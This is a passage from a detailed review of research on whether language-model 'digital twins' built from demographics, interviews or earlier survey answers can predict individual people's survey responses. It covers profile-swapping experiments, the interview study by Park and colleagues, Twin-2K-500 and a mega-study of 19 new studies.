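Giving a model the wrong country name shows how it reacts to one false fact, but Wang's personas contained none of the person's earlier answers, so the model had little besides labels to use. In *Necessary for What?*, Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models both a demographic profile and some of the person's own answers, then paired one person's profile with another person's answers.

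The researchers used two surveys of Americans. One was a 2019 wave of the Pew Research Center's panel, with 1,000 respondents and 63 questions on economic inequality. The other, from the International Social Survey Programme, had 1,513 respondents and 27 questions on national identity, immigration and trust in institutions. For each prediction, the prompt contained eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. The researchers kept those answers the same and varied the demographic profile. They either omitted the profile, used the respondent's own 15 demographic facts, or used those of another respondent chosen at random. On the Pew data, they also tried a census record of an unrelated person and a synthetic persona, an invented person from a collection that matches census statistics.

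Suppose each respondent's answers are paired with someone else's demographic profile. Carol has a modest income, but her eight answers appear beside the profile of a wealthy young man from California, and the model has to predict whether she owns shares. Researchers can group the predictions by respondents' real incomes, which puts Carol's with those for people on modest incomes, or by the incomes in the prompts, which puts hers with those for the wealthy. A gap between rich and poor should appear in the first grouping if the model relies on respondents' own answers, and in the second if it relies on the label. Aspen Wang and colleagues call a model label-following when more of the real group differences appear in the second grouping than in the first.

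The effect of the income label is very clear in predictions of share ownership. Americans with incomes of at least $100,000 are 45 percentage points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The median model's predictions showed a gap of 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when grouped by people's actual income.

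The researchers repeated this for 1,281 differences between groups in the Pew data, each at least 5 points among the human respondents and unlikely to be due to chance. A model reproduced a difference if its answers showed one in the same direction that met the same criteria. The table gives the median for eleven open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

| Profile beside the eight answers | How the researchers sorted the predictions | Real differences reproduced |
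|---|---|---|
| None | By the respondent's real group | 23% |
| The respondent's own | By the respondent's real group | 42% |
| Another respondent's | By the respondent's real group | 12% |
| Another respondent's | By the group in the prompt | 36% |
| An unrelated census record | By the respondent's real group | 13% |
| A synthetic persona | By the respondent's real group | 18% |

Models therefore reproduce most of the same group differences when each profile is attached to the wrong person, as long as the predictions are sorted by the group in the profile. Of the differences that models reproduced with correct profiles, 80% also appeared this way. Label-following was weaker in the national identity survey, where the share was 57%. In that survey, models given another respondent's profile reproduced 25% of the differences when predictions were sorted by the group in the prompt and 12% when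 they were sorted by the respondent's real group. To rule out coincidence, the researchers applied the same random sorting to predictions made without any profile, and about 1% of the differences appeared.

Relying on the labels is partly reasonable, because nobody told the models that the profiles belonged to someone else. The researchers also fitted a regression to other people's answers, with the same eight answers and the correct profiles as inputs. When they gave it the wrong profiles, it followed the labels too, but it got more out of the eight answers. Sorted by respondents' real groups, its predictions still reproduced 27% of the differences in the Pew data and 15% in the national identity survey, compared with 12% for the median language model in both. So the language models got too little from the person's own answers, at least in the Pew data, though the regression had only a small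 advantage in the national identity survey.

The model was also given only eight answers, and because the researchers chose them by a fixed rule, some may have had little to do with the question. A model given hundreds of relevant answers might rely less on the label, although Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which had such records, still answered much like twins given only demographics.

### What the profile is useful for

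Adding the respondent's own profile to the eight answers barely improved predictions for individuals, lowering the median model's Brier score by 3% in the Pew data and 1% in the national identity survey. This improvement was slightly larger than the regression's, so the models left little demographic information unused. Profiles from census records and synthetic personas made most models' predictions for individuals less accurate than they were with no profile.

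This is consistent with the strong effect on group differences, as the 60% and 40% example shows. A fact that shifts the predictions for an entire group by 20 points produces an obvious gap between groups but explains only 4% of the variation between people. A simulation can therefore reproduce a well-known gap between Republicans and Democrats without predicting any individual much better, so reproducing such a gap is weak evidence that digital twins work.

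For estimates of the whole population, it mostly didn't matter whose profile the open-weight models received. When they had only the eight answers, 22% to 51% of their simulated answers would have to change to match the human distribution, compared with about 2% for the regression. Adding the respondent's own profile reduced the median model's error by less than 1 percentage point, and a random respondent's profile helped about as much. Without the eight answers, both correct and random profiles reduced the error by 8 to 10 points. Much of this gain may come from having the model answer as various kinds of people instead of giving its default answer. To reproduce differences between groups, though, the models needed the correct profiles. Without the eight answers, they reproduced 40% of the differences in the Pew data with correct profiles, compared with about 1% with random ones.

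Aspen Wang and colleagues also tested three hosted models, which companies run on their own servers, on the Pew questions. The correct profile improved individual predictions about twice as much for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra as for the median open-weight model. For GPT-6.1 Terra, a random profile improved population estimates only a third as much as the correct one did. Stronger models may therefore make better use of what a profile says about the person. But even the best models, open-weight or hosted, reproduced only about 60% of the group differences, compared with 82% for the regression.

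Which facts help depends on what the researcher wants to compare. Shortening the profile from 15 facts to ten removed religion, among other facts, and the share of religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. Models did almost as well as before on comparisons between groups whose attribute stayed in the profile. More detail can also reduce accuracy. Synthetic personas with nine facts, including occupation and city, gave worse population estimates than no profile at all. In the European data, adding education, employment and income to a profile that named the country made the ranking of countries less accurate, and removing income alone restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

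A likely reason is that models react to facts that are irrelevant to the question. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) changed one demographic fact at a time and found that every field affected the models' answers. They warn that this can create demographic effects that don't exist among people. A regression fitted to human answers to the question can learn to ignore a useless fact, but a language model without those answers has to guess from its training which facts matter.

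Extra facts also reduce privacy. In the Pew data, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents and the eight earlier answers singled out 18%, but together they singled out 90%. For a population estimate, there is little reason to put a respondent's real profile in the prompt, since an invented one works about as well for most of the models.

### Too alike or too different

Even with correct profiles, the models in this test made groups look too similar. The median model missed 55% of the real differences between groups in the Pew data, and its typical difference was about a fifth of the real size in both surveys. For example, Black Americans were 20 points less likely than White Americans to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a priority for the federal government, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. The regression recovered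 74% of the typical difference in the Pew data and 55% in the national identity survey.

The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes, such as what the government should be responsible for. Income predicts savings fairly directly, so a model can infer a lot about savings from an income label, whereas attitudes vary more within every group. Models also reversed some attitude differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income, but seven models made atheists more likely to say so.

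Smith reported that the Pew Research Center's synthetic respondents instead tended to exaggerate such differences. Pew's design partly resembled the one above. According to Aspen Wang and colleagues, Pew gave a language model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, had it complete new questionnaires as that person, and compared the results by race, age and party. These were full personas of real people, so one would hope they would not exaggerate group differences. Pew has a stake in human polling. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, said in a Pew Q&A that the Center interviews only real people and cited ethical and scientific concerns about replacing them.

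Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration when personas contained only demographic information. The gap between the most and least favourable groups was two to four times as large in the models' answers as in people's answers. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. That case is extreme. In most of their tests, the median excess in variation explained was between 3 and 14 percentage points, though it was positive for both small and large models and in both surveys.

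Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers obtain the answers. Aspen Wang and colleagues used the probability that a model assigned to every answer option, while Pew drew one answer for each respondent. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of supporting the subsidy to one group and 40% to another. The probabilities show a 20-point gap, but if the model gives its most likely answer each time, everyone in the first group supports the subsidy and everyone in the second opposes it. Opinions within each group then look nearly universal, as Pew also found. Random draws in proportion to the probabilities would preserve the 20-point gap, so this explanation works only to the extent that a model chooses the most likely option more often than its probability implies.

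It can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found exaggeration both when they asked the model for a single answer and when they asked it to write down a probability for each option. Differences between models can't fully explain it either. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, which flattened group differences in one study and exaggerated them in the other. However, the probability a model writes down can differ from the one it assigns internally to the same answer, so even the two sets of probabilities aren't directly comparable.

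The results probably depend heavily on which differences each study counted. A model that produced an 8-point gap between any two groups on every question would flatten a real gap of 20 points and exaggerate a real gap of 2 points fourfold. Aspen Wang and colleagues measured flattening only among groups that really differed by at least 5 points, which favours a finding of flattening. Chen and colleagues included questions on which the groups hardly differed, where a model can hardly err except by overstating the gap. They also had models answer for only about 100 people per question but took the human gaps from the full surveys. This may have added to the exaggeration, because the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups tends to be too large by chance.

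A model can also shrink the gap between groups while overstating how much of the variation group membership explains. Suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Group membership explains about 4% of the variation. If a model gives the groups averages of 2.9 and 3.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 within each, it halves the gap, but group membership now explains 50% of the variation. Low variation within groups could explain some of the most striking percentages Chen and colleagues report, but not the larger gaps they also measured directly.

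Topic also matters. Ratto found that the same models compressed differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and that two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in opposite ways on the same question. The models also erased differences between groups in access to services and other lived experience. That seems to conflict with the finding that models reproduce differences in circumstances well. Perhaps savings and debts are easier to reproduce because they follow more closely from income than experiences such as getting a doctor's appointment do. To find out how much each explanation contributes, a study would have to use one set of simulated answers to report the gap between groups, the spread within them and the effect of drawing single answers, for both large and small real differences.

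### Groups without disagreement

The spread within groups matters most for predicting individuals. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models given an identity in the prompt portray members of a group as more alike than they are. They called this flattening, but Aspen Wang and colleagues use the same word for shrinking the differences between groups. A model can shrink both kinds of difference at once, as in the example with the narrow spread. In the European data, the standard deviation of Qwen's answers was about 0.6 times that of the human answers, and most of the variation in its answers within countries was random.

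Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that a model's portrayal of a group can resemble what outsiders say about the group more than what its members say themselves. That would fit one result from the national identity survey. In six of the eleven models, simulated respondents of Mexican origin were less likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, while the real respondents had reported the reverse. The regression fitted to human answers reversed none of these differences. Simulating more people of Mexican origin wouldn't correct such an error, because a mistaken idea of the group affects every simulated member in the same direction, whereas random mistakes about individuals cancel out in a large sample.

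## What a person's interview or earlier answers add

A model can't infer from demographics alone that Carol supports the solar subsidy and Diane opposes it, but it might infer Carol's view from something she said in an interview. The best evidence that models use such information comes from Park and colleagues. Their simulations matched people's answers much more often when based on interviews and earlier answers than when based only on demographics.

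### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

In the summer of 2024, a survey firm recruited American adults for Park and colleagues, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant first spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, an academic study that interviews people across the United States about their lives. The researchers used another team's script so that they couldn't tailor the interview to their test questions. The script asks for the person's life story, then covers family, work, health, money, religion, experiences with the police and political views. One model read the questions aloud, another transcribed the replies, and OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether to follow up or move on. On average, the interviewer added 82 follow-up questions to the 99 in the script, and participants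 spoke about 6,500 words.

The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. About two weeks later, 1,052 of them repeated everything except the interview.

For each participant, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 5.5 with five descriptions. The demographic description gave only ideology, party, race, gender and age. Another was a short paragraph in which the participant had described themselves as if to a stranger. The other three contained the participant's survey answers, the interview transcript, or both. When the model had to predict a survey answer, the researchers removed that answer from the description. For the Big Five, they removed every answer about the trait being predicted.

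### How much the simulations improve

An earlier 2026 revision of the study used GPT-4o. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, its normalized accuracy on the General Social Survey was 0.83 with interviews, 0.86 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics. The current version gives results for both models, and its GPT-4o figure for demographics is 0.71, slightly lower than before. The table shows the share of items on which the simulation gave exactly the participant's answer, with normalized accuracy in parentheses.

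| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| Self-written paragraph | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| Survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, while a baseline that always predicted the most common answer scored 59.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 closed two thirds of that gap when given interviews and survey answers, but almost none of it when given demographics and the self-written paragraphs.

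The newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o with every description, but richer descriptions helped both models about equally. Compared with demographics alone, interviews and survey answers together raised accuracy by 12.1 points for GPT-4o and 12.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model seems to be better at predicting how Americans answer in general, but no better at using what a particular person said.

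A gain in exact matches could still come from better guesses about what most people answer. To test this, Park and colleagues prompted the model with an empty persona and compared its answers with those from simulations of 200 participants. The demographic simulations matched the empty persona 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the empty persona 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The richer descriptions therefore moved the answers away from the model's default and towards the individual.

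A similar test compared each simulation with both the person and the demographic simulation. Simulations built from the self-written paragraphs agreed with the demographic simulation 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic simulation. That margin is small, but the test favours the demographic simulation, because two simulations from the same model share its tendencies and a person's answers vary partly at random.

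For items with ordered answers, the researchers report a type of correlation that statisticians normally calculate across people. It was 0.64 between participants' answers and those of the simulations given the most information, compared with 0.76 between participants' original and repeated answers.

The simulated answers were still more closely tied to group membership than people's real answers. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations, and 0.38 in the simulations that used interviews and survey answers. A model given a two-hour interview with Carol may therefore still make her answers somewhat more consistently conservative than they really are.

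Part of the gain may also come from more detailed demographics. The demographic description had only five facts, while an interview also reveals a person's education, job, income, religion, marital status and neighbourhood. A model could use these to place Carol in a narrower group, such as married Protestant nurses in small towns, without using anything that distinguishes her from the rest of that group. To rule this out, the researchers would have to give the demographic simulation the same facts.

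Some of the gain may also have come from moods or habits that affected all of a person's answers on the same occasion. The researchers checked the predictions against participants' answers from two weeks later. Accuracy fell by about 2 points for the simulations with both interviews and survey answers, by 1.6 points for those with survey answers alone and by 0.9 points for those with interviews alone. It barely changed for the demographic simulations. But the simulations with both were still 10 points more accurate than the demographic ones, so most of the gain reflects something that lasted at least two weeks.

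Three of the authors cofounded Simile, the start-up that sells such simulations, and a fourth holds equity in it. The study's design, data collection and first analyses predate the company, but the revisions came after its founding.

### Were the answers already in the interview?

An interview this long may contain the answers to the test questions. For example, the script includes the General Social Survey's question about whether people think of themselves as Democrats, Republicans or independents, in nearly the same words. A model could then score well by copying the person's answers from the interview.

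Park and colleagues paired every survey item with every interview question, making 54,694 pairs, and had GPT-4.1 flag pairs that covered the same information. They checked the flagged pairs by hand, reviewed the uncertain ones and hired a person to classify 500 pairs independently. They then dropped 27 of the 177 items because they overlapped with the interview. Most of these were questions about the background of participants and their families. All the accuracy figures above are for the remaining 150 items. Including the dropped items would have raised the interview simulations' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

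This screening removes repeated questions, but an answer can also come up in reply to a different question. For example, someone asked about their health may say they are too ill to work, which answers a survey question about employment. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and look for the answer to each of the 150 items. On average, a transcript directly contained the answers to 10.5% of the items and implied the answers to another 31%.

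The transcripts contained or implied 70% of the answers to items about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of the answers about political attitudes and votes, with 2% appearing directly. The implied answers ranged from near certainties to loose guesses. One participant had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, so they were unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Another called themselves very liberal in almost all situations, which the model used as a clue to their view of the death penalty. The second inference uses something the person said, but it is close to stereotyping.

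The interview simulations were 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones even on items whose answers the transcripts neither contained nor implied. These items make up about 59% of the total, so they contribute roughly 3 of the 9 points that interviews add overall. The other 6 points come from items whose answers the transcripts contained or implied.

The screening is therefore good evidence that the model didn't merely copy answers to repeated questions. Finding an answer elsewhere in a transcript does distinguish Carol from Diane, and it helps a researcher who wants to fill gaps in a questionnaire. But a pollster with a new question needs to know whether the model can predict people's answers on subjects unrelated to their interviews, and the screening doesn't show that it can.

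The economic games provide such a test. No transcript contained a statement of how the person would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The richer descriptions didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for every person gave 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was some room for improvement. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what people value but not how they act on it when money is at stake.

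A person's other survey answers can also reveal the answer the model has to predict. The same screening found no two General Social Survey items that asked the same thing, but closely related items remained in the descriptions. For example, when the model had to predict someone's view of sex before marriage, it could use their view of sex between young teenagers. By the researchers' labels, the other survey answers contained or implied the answers to 55% of the items. Survey answers worked best for predicting attitudes, while interviews worked best for items about background, work, religion and well-being. This may be why the two together were more accurate than either alone.

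### Twin-2K-500

Other researchers couldn't download the interviews, which are too personal to publish. Toubia and colleagues created Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with detailed personal records, behavioural experiments and a retest. They recruited 2,509 Americans in early 2025, and 2,058 of them completed all four waves.

The personas are built from answers to 412 of the dataset's 500 questions. Of these, 279 measure personality, 85 test reasoning and knowledge, 34 measure economic preferences and 14 cover demographics. The other 88 questions, used as the test, come from 16 classic experiments on errors of judgment and a pricing study in which participants decided whether to buy each of 40 products at randomly chosen prices. The fourth wave repeated these 88 questions, with each person in the same experimental condition as before.

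In the original evaluation, twins built with GPT-4.1-mini had an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random answers and 81.7% for participants' own repeated answers. The twins therefore reached 88% of retest consistency. Toubia and colleagues also tried other models, formats and instructions, and accuracy stayed between about 68% and 72%. More recent models did no better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* repeated the test with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were within the range random answers produced.

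The original evaluation had no demographics-only persona, so we can't tell from the 88% how much the 412 earlier answers contributed. When Peng and colleagues later ran new studies with the same participants, full personas were no more accurate than demographic ones.

On many of the test questions, the personas also had little chance to affect the answers. One question asked whether participants would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of the twins did. In another task, every twin chose the best strategy for guessing a random sequence, compared with only about 30% of people. In a third, participants saw an arbitrary high or low number before estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Almost 99% of the twins gave the correct number, 54.

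Toubia and colleagues suggest that models have trouble imitating human mistakes and can't set aside facts they learned in training. The records may also have lacked relevant information. A score for empathy or need for uniqueness is a weak predictor of whether someone would refuse a vaccine, whereas Park and colleagues mostly used people's social attitudes to predict other social attitudes.

### Which records help with which questions

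The largest gain in correlation across people comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, which used the German Socio-Economic Panel. The panel has interviewed the same households for decades and was not designed for building twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann had three open-weight models answer 183 questions as each of 500 participants. They gave the models a demographic description of the person, then added up to 728 of the person's other answers. The description already contained 38 facts, compared with five in the one used by Park's team, so a gain from the added answers is less likely to come from extra demographic detail.

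Averaged over all models and prompts, the full record raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and the correlation across people by 0.22. Qwen 3's twins had the highest correlation, which rose from 0.30 with demographics to 0.59 with the full record, but their accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 76.7%. The extra answers helped most on questions that the model often got wrong with an empty persona. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions by this measure and by 2.2 points on the easiest third.

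The researchers think that the panel's questions reveal more about individuals than the personality scales in Twin-2K-500. The answers to the test questions were also easier to infer from a person's record. Fewer than 4% of the questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, and most of the rest were about topics like housing, jobs, income and migration. A person's rent, household size and working hours narrow down many other facts about them. The panel also includes many refugees and other migrants, and large differences between them and other residents can raise a correlation calculated across people.

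Gains were smaller for questions about expectations and judgments. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 3 to predict attitudes to retirement among people aged 50 and over in France, Germany and Spain. They gave the model either seven demographic facts or about 175 of the person's answers to a survey on health, ageing and finances. Several of the researchers work for the insurer AXA, and two also worked on the study by Park's team.

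The correlation between predicted and actual answers rose from 0.44 to 0.50 for people's estimated chance of reaching a certain age, and from 0.08 to 0.28 for their estimated chance of still working full-time after 63. A random forest, a conventional method that learns from other people's answers to the same question, reached 0.54 and 0.44 respectively. The records therefore contained useful information that the language model did not use, at least without such examples to learn from.

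For questions with separate answer categories, Garzón and colleagues used the weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes a model for choosing an answer too often or missing people who gave it. The score rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for how far ahead people plan their finances, from 0.53 to 0.60 for their tolerance of financial risk, and from 0.23 to 0.28 for a question about compound interest. The average gain was 0.12 when including nine questions on other topics, such as health and work.

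Some of this gain probably comes from correcting the model's default answer. With demographics alone, the model answered the compound interest question correctly for nearly everyone, although many real respondents got it wrong. For a question about needing help with medical instructions, the F1 score rose from 0.28 to 0.67, and the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human distribution fell from 67% to 15%. A model can raise its F1 score a lot by learning that most people need little help, without learning who the exceptions are.

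The study's main result, an average improvement of 29% across 15 questions, concerns only how well the distributions match, so it isn't evidence of individual prediction.

Personality scores are a much shorter record. In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, Stojanov (2026) had GPT-4o complete a questionnaire on 91 psychological constructs as each of 177 participants. Adding a person's Big Five scores to their demographics made the answers vary much more between people, closer to the human spread. But it only modestly improved the correlation with people's actual scores and the similarity between simulated and real individual profiles, so the simulated people often didn't differ from one another in the ways the real people did. Most of the reduction in error came from averaging several simulated responses for the same person, which suggests that a single response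 contains a lot of random variation.

The Facebook posts used by Di Cursi and colleagues gave even less consistent results. Di Cursi and colleagues didn't test a demographics-only persona, so the posts can only be compared with no information. When GPT-4 answered one question at a time, the posts reduced its average error on a five-point scale from 0.69 to 0.60 for agreeableness and from 0.58 to 0.50 for openness. For Llama 3.1, which answered the whole questionnaire at once, the error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68. Random draws from a published distribution of scores had an error of 0.75, so the posts mostly corrected a very poor default answer. Longer excerpts didn't consistently help. When given a person's actual Big Five scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 produced answers that matched them fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its main difficulty was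 inferring personality from the posts.

The table summarizes the gains. The scores aren't comparable with one another, and lower is better for the errors.

| Study | Information added | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Interview and survey answers | Exact matches, General Social Survey | 60.4% to 72.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Interview and survey answers | Average error, economic games | 0.27 to 0.29 |
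| Kinzinger and Hartmann | 728 survey answers | Correlation across people, best result | 0.30 to 0.59 |
| Garzón and colleagues | About 175 survey answers | Correlation across people, average of three questions | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Garzón and colleagues | About 175 survey answers | Weighted F1, average of 12 questions | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Stojanov | Big Five scores | Correlation across people, 91 constructs | Modest increase |
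| Di Cursi and colleagues | Facebook posts (compared with no information) | Average error, GPT-4 on agreeableness | 0.69 to 0.60 |

The relevance of a record seems to matter more than its length. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested this by predicting Big Five answers from different parts of people's records. The answers most relevant to the Big Five predicted nearly as well as the complete record and sometimes better, while demographics alone gave lower correlations across people. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* likewise found that an interview's content affected accuracy more than demographics did, and that its relevance mattered more than its length.

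This would explain why the accuracy of the simulations by Park's team fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview. The remaining text, about 1,300 words, preserved roughly three quarters of the gain over demographics. People's views and circumstances probably came up several times in a two-hour interview. In the German panel, by contrast, the first 182 additional answers didn't raise average accuracy, and most of the improvement came from the next 364. Kinzinger and Hartmann had started with the questions on which people's answers varied most, but this order worked no better than a random one. They didn't try choosing answers by their relevance to the question being predicted.

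Summaries save space but can lose detail. When Park's team replaced the interviews with bullet points, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point, so the model relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it. Summarizing survey answers lowered accuracy more. With the full German record, all three models were less accurate when they received a written summary than when they received the original questions and answers, by up to 9.8 points. One participant had chosen the lowest of six options for how far a statement about getting annoyed applied to her. Her summary recorded that she doesn't get annoyed but left out how strongly she rejected the statement.

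## The same people answer new studies

Someone's earlier answers help a model most when they bear on the question it has to answer for that person. But people who build digital twins usually want to ask them something new. Peng and colleagues tested how well twins answer new questions by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies and giving each person's twin the same questions.

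### Nineteen studies by 23 researchers

The paper has 23 authors, mostly at Columbia University, who designed the studies around their own research interests. Participants rated how likely they were to share odd news headlines, judged political donors who give to both parties, and answered questions about hiring algorithms, online tracking, hidden fees and redistribution. Some studies reused published experiments, while others used unpublished material. The studies ran between April and June 2025 with 1,784 participants, who each took part in seven or eight studies on average.

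Each persona contained one person's answers to about 500 questions, this time including the 88 that Toubia and colleagues had held back for testing. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, received a persona and the questionnaire from one study. The prompt included an instruction to allow for human limitations, uncertainty and biases. If a study had several versions, the twin got the version its person had seen.

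Before running the studies, the researchers publicly registered 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share an article. They also registered correlation across people as their measure of performance, and a comparison between subject areas. They added accuracy, the comparison between kinds of persona and the analysis of stereotyping later, so those results are exploratory. The full personas did best on correlation, which counts in their favour because the researchers had chosen that measure in advance.

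*Science Advances* published the study in September 2026, with the same average accuracy and correlation for the twins as in the preprint. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported a significantly positive correlation for 128 outcomes. The journal version reports 97 because it corrects for testing so many outcomes at once.

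### What each kind of persona adds

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only (14 facts) | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means that the twins' answers were off by about 1.5 points on average. With an empty persona, the average error grows by less than a tenth of a point. With demographics only, it grows by about a hundredth of a point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Almost 90% of the full persona's advantage over random answers remains when the prompt contains nothing about the person, so most of that advantage comes from what the model has learned about how people generally answer.

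The personal record looks more useful when judged by correlation. The 14 demographic facts raise the correlation by 0.065 over the empty persona, and the hundreds of other answers in the record raise it by another 0.052, so those answers did help the model tell people apart. If answers followed a bell curve, the full personas would put two random people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues liken a correlation of 0.2 to the one between height and intelligence.

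### Better order without closer answers

The gain in correlation was much larger for some outcomes. One study examined whether writing about a past experience changes how people feel. Some participants rated how much they felt in control of their lives, and the researchers turned these ratings into a score for lack of control. The scores of twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.105 with people's scores, compared with 0.555 for twins given full personas. The full personas include long personality questionnaires, with items such as whether the person is depressed, so the model probably had relevant information.

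Accuracy for the same outcome rose only from 0.892 to 0.907, a small gain compared with the fivefold increase in the correlation. Peng and colleagues call accuracy virtually unchanged, which slightly understates the change. The average error fell by about a seventh, and the gain of 0.015 is more than seven times the average gain across all outcomes.

The two measures can diverge partly because all the twins may share an error, which lowers accuracy but not the correlation. Carol's record, for example, can help the model rank her above Diane without correcting an error it makes for both. The twins' answers showed more trust than the participants' answers, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They also showed far more knowledge of hidden fees and reproduced some textbook effects that the participants didn't show. The twins' average answers differed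 from the participants' averages by about a third of a standard deviation.

The other reason is that differences between twins add error unless they match the differences between people closely enough. Cronbach and Gleser's formula for comparing two profiles shows this when applied to one item across people. With $m$ and $s$ now for the mean and standard deviation of the human answers, $\hat m$ and $\hat s$ for those of the twins' answers, and $r$ for the correlation across people, the mean squared error can be written as

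$$(\hat m - m)^2 + s^2 + \hat s^2 - 2r\hat s s.$$

If every twin gave the twins' average answer instead, the last two terms would disappear. The differences between twins therefore reduce the error only if

$$\hat s < 2rs.$$

With a correlation of 0.197, the twins are more accurate than they would be if they all gave the same answer only if their standard deviation is less than 0.39 times the human one. Above that limit, they are less accurate, even though their answers contain real information about who scores higher. In the writing study, the twins' standard deviations on the main measures were 0.53 to 0.99 times the human ones. For lack of control, where the correlation was 0.555, the limit is 1.11, so the variation improved accuracy. The formula is for squared errors, whereas the accuracy score uses absolute errors, but the trade-off is similar.

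### Do the twins answer as their demographic group?

Peng and colleagues also compared the twins' answers with one another. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the full-persona answers and three other sets:

| Compared with the full-persona answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Demographics-only answers | 0.132 |
| Empty-persona answers | 0.175 |
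| The person's own answers | 0.252 |

The full-persona twins were therefore closest to the twins that knew only the person's demographics. The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on demographics instead of the rest of the record, which they call stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, which carries the publisher's news release, explains the term as answering like an average woman rather than an individual woman.

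The distances are weaker evidence for this than they look, because people don't reproduce their own answers exactly either. When Toubia and colleagues retested this panel on other questions, people's second answers were on average 0.183 away from their first. If people are about as consistent on the new questions, Carol's second set of answers would be further from her first than the full-persona answers are from the demographic ones.

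The full-persona answer could also be close to the demographic twin's because both stay near the model's default answer. Suppose the default for the solar question is 3 out of 5, and Carol's demographics don't change it. Her full record moves it to 3.2, while Carol herself answers 5. The full-persona answer is then 0.2 from the demographic answer and 1.8 from Carol's, even though demographics had no influence on it.

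The default can't explain everything, though. If demographics had no effect, the demographic twins would answer like the empty ones, and the full-persona twins would be about equally far from both. The full-persona twins were closer to the demographic twins, so the two kinds of persona must move the answers partly in the same direction. The person's particular demographics may not be the cause. Any description of an ordinary American might move the model away from its default answers, and Aspen Wang and colleagues found that a random respondent's profile could improve population estimates about as much as the correct one. Giving each twin another participant's demographics would test whether the particular demographics matter.

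Some reliance on demographics is also reasonable. The full persona contains the same 14 facts, and when the rest of Carol's record is barely relevant to a question, the best prediction for her is close to the best prediction for women like her. The records seem to have been of limited use here, since a conventional statistical model trained on them and on up to 650 people's answers to each question stayed below a correlation of 0.29. To show that the twins rely too much on demographics, one would have to show that better predictions are possible from the same records.

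The study on hidden fees contains more direct evidence of stereotyping. Conservatives supported price regulation less than liberals did, among both the participants and their twins. But according to Peng and colleagues, the twins exaggerated the link with ideology, and liberals' twins were too supportive of regulation. Unlike the distance test, this study compares a label's effect among the twins with its effect among the people they simulate.

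### Too little variation, or too much

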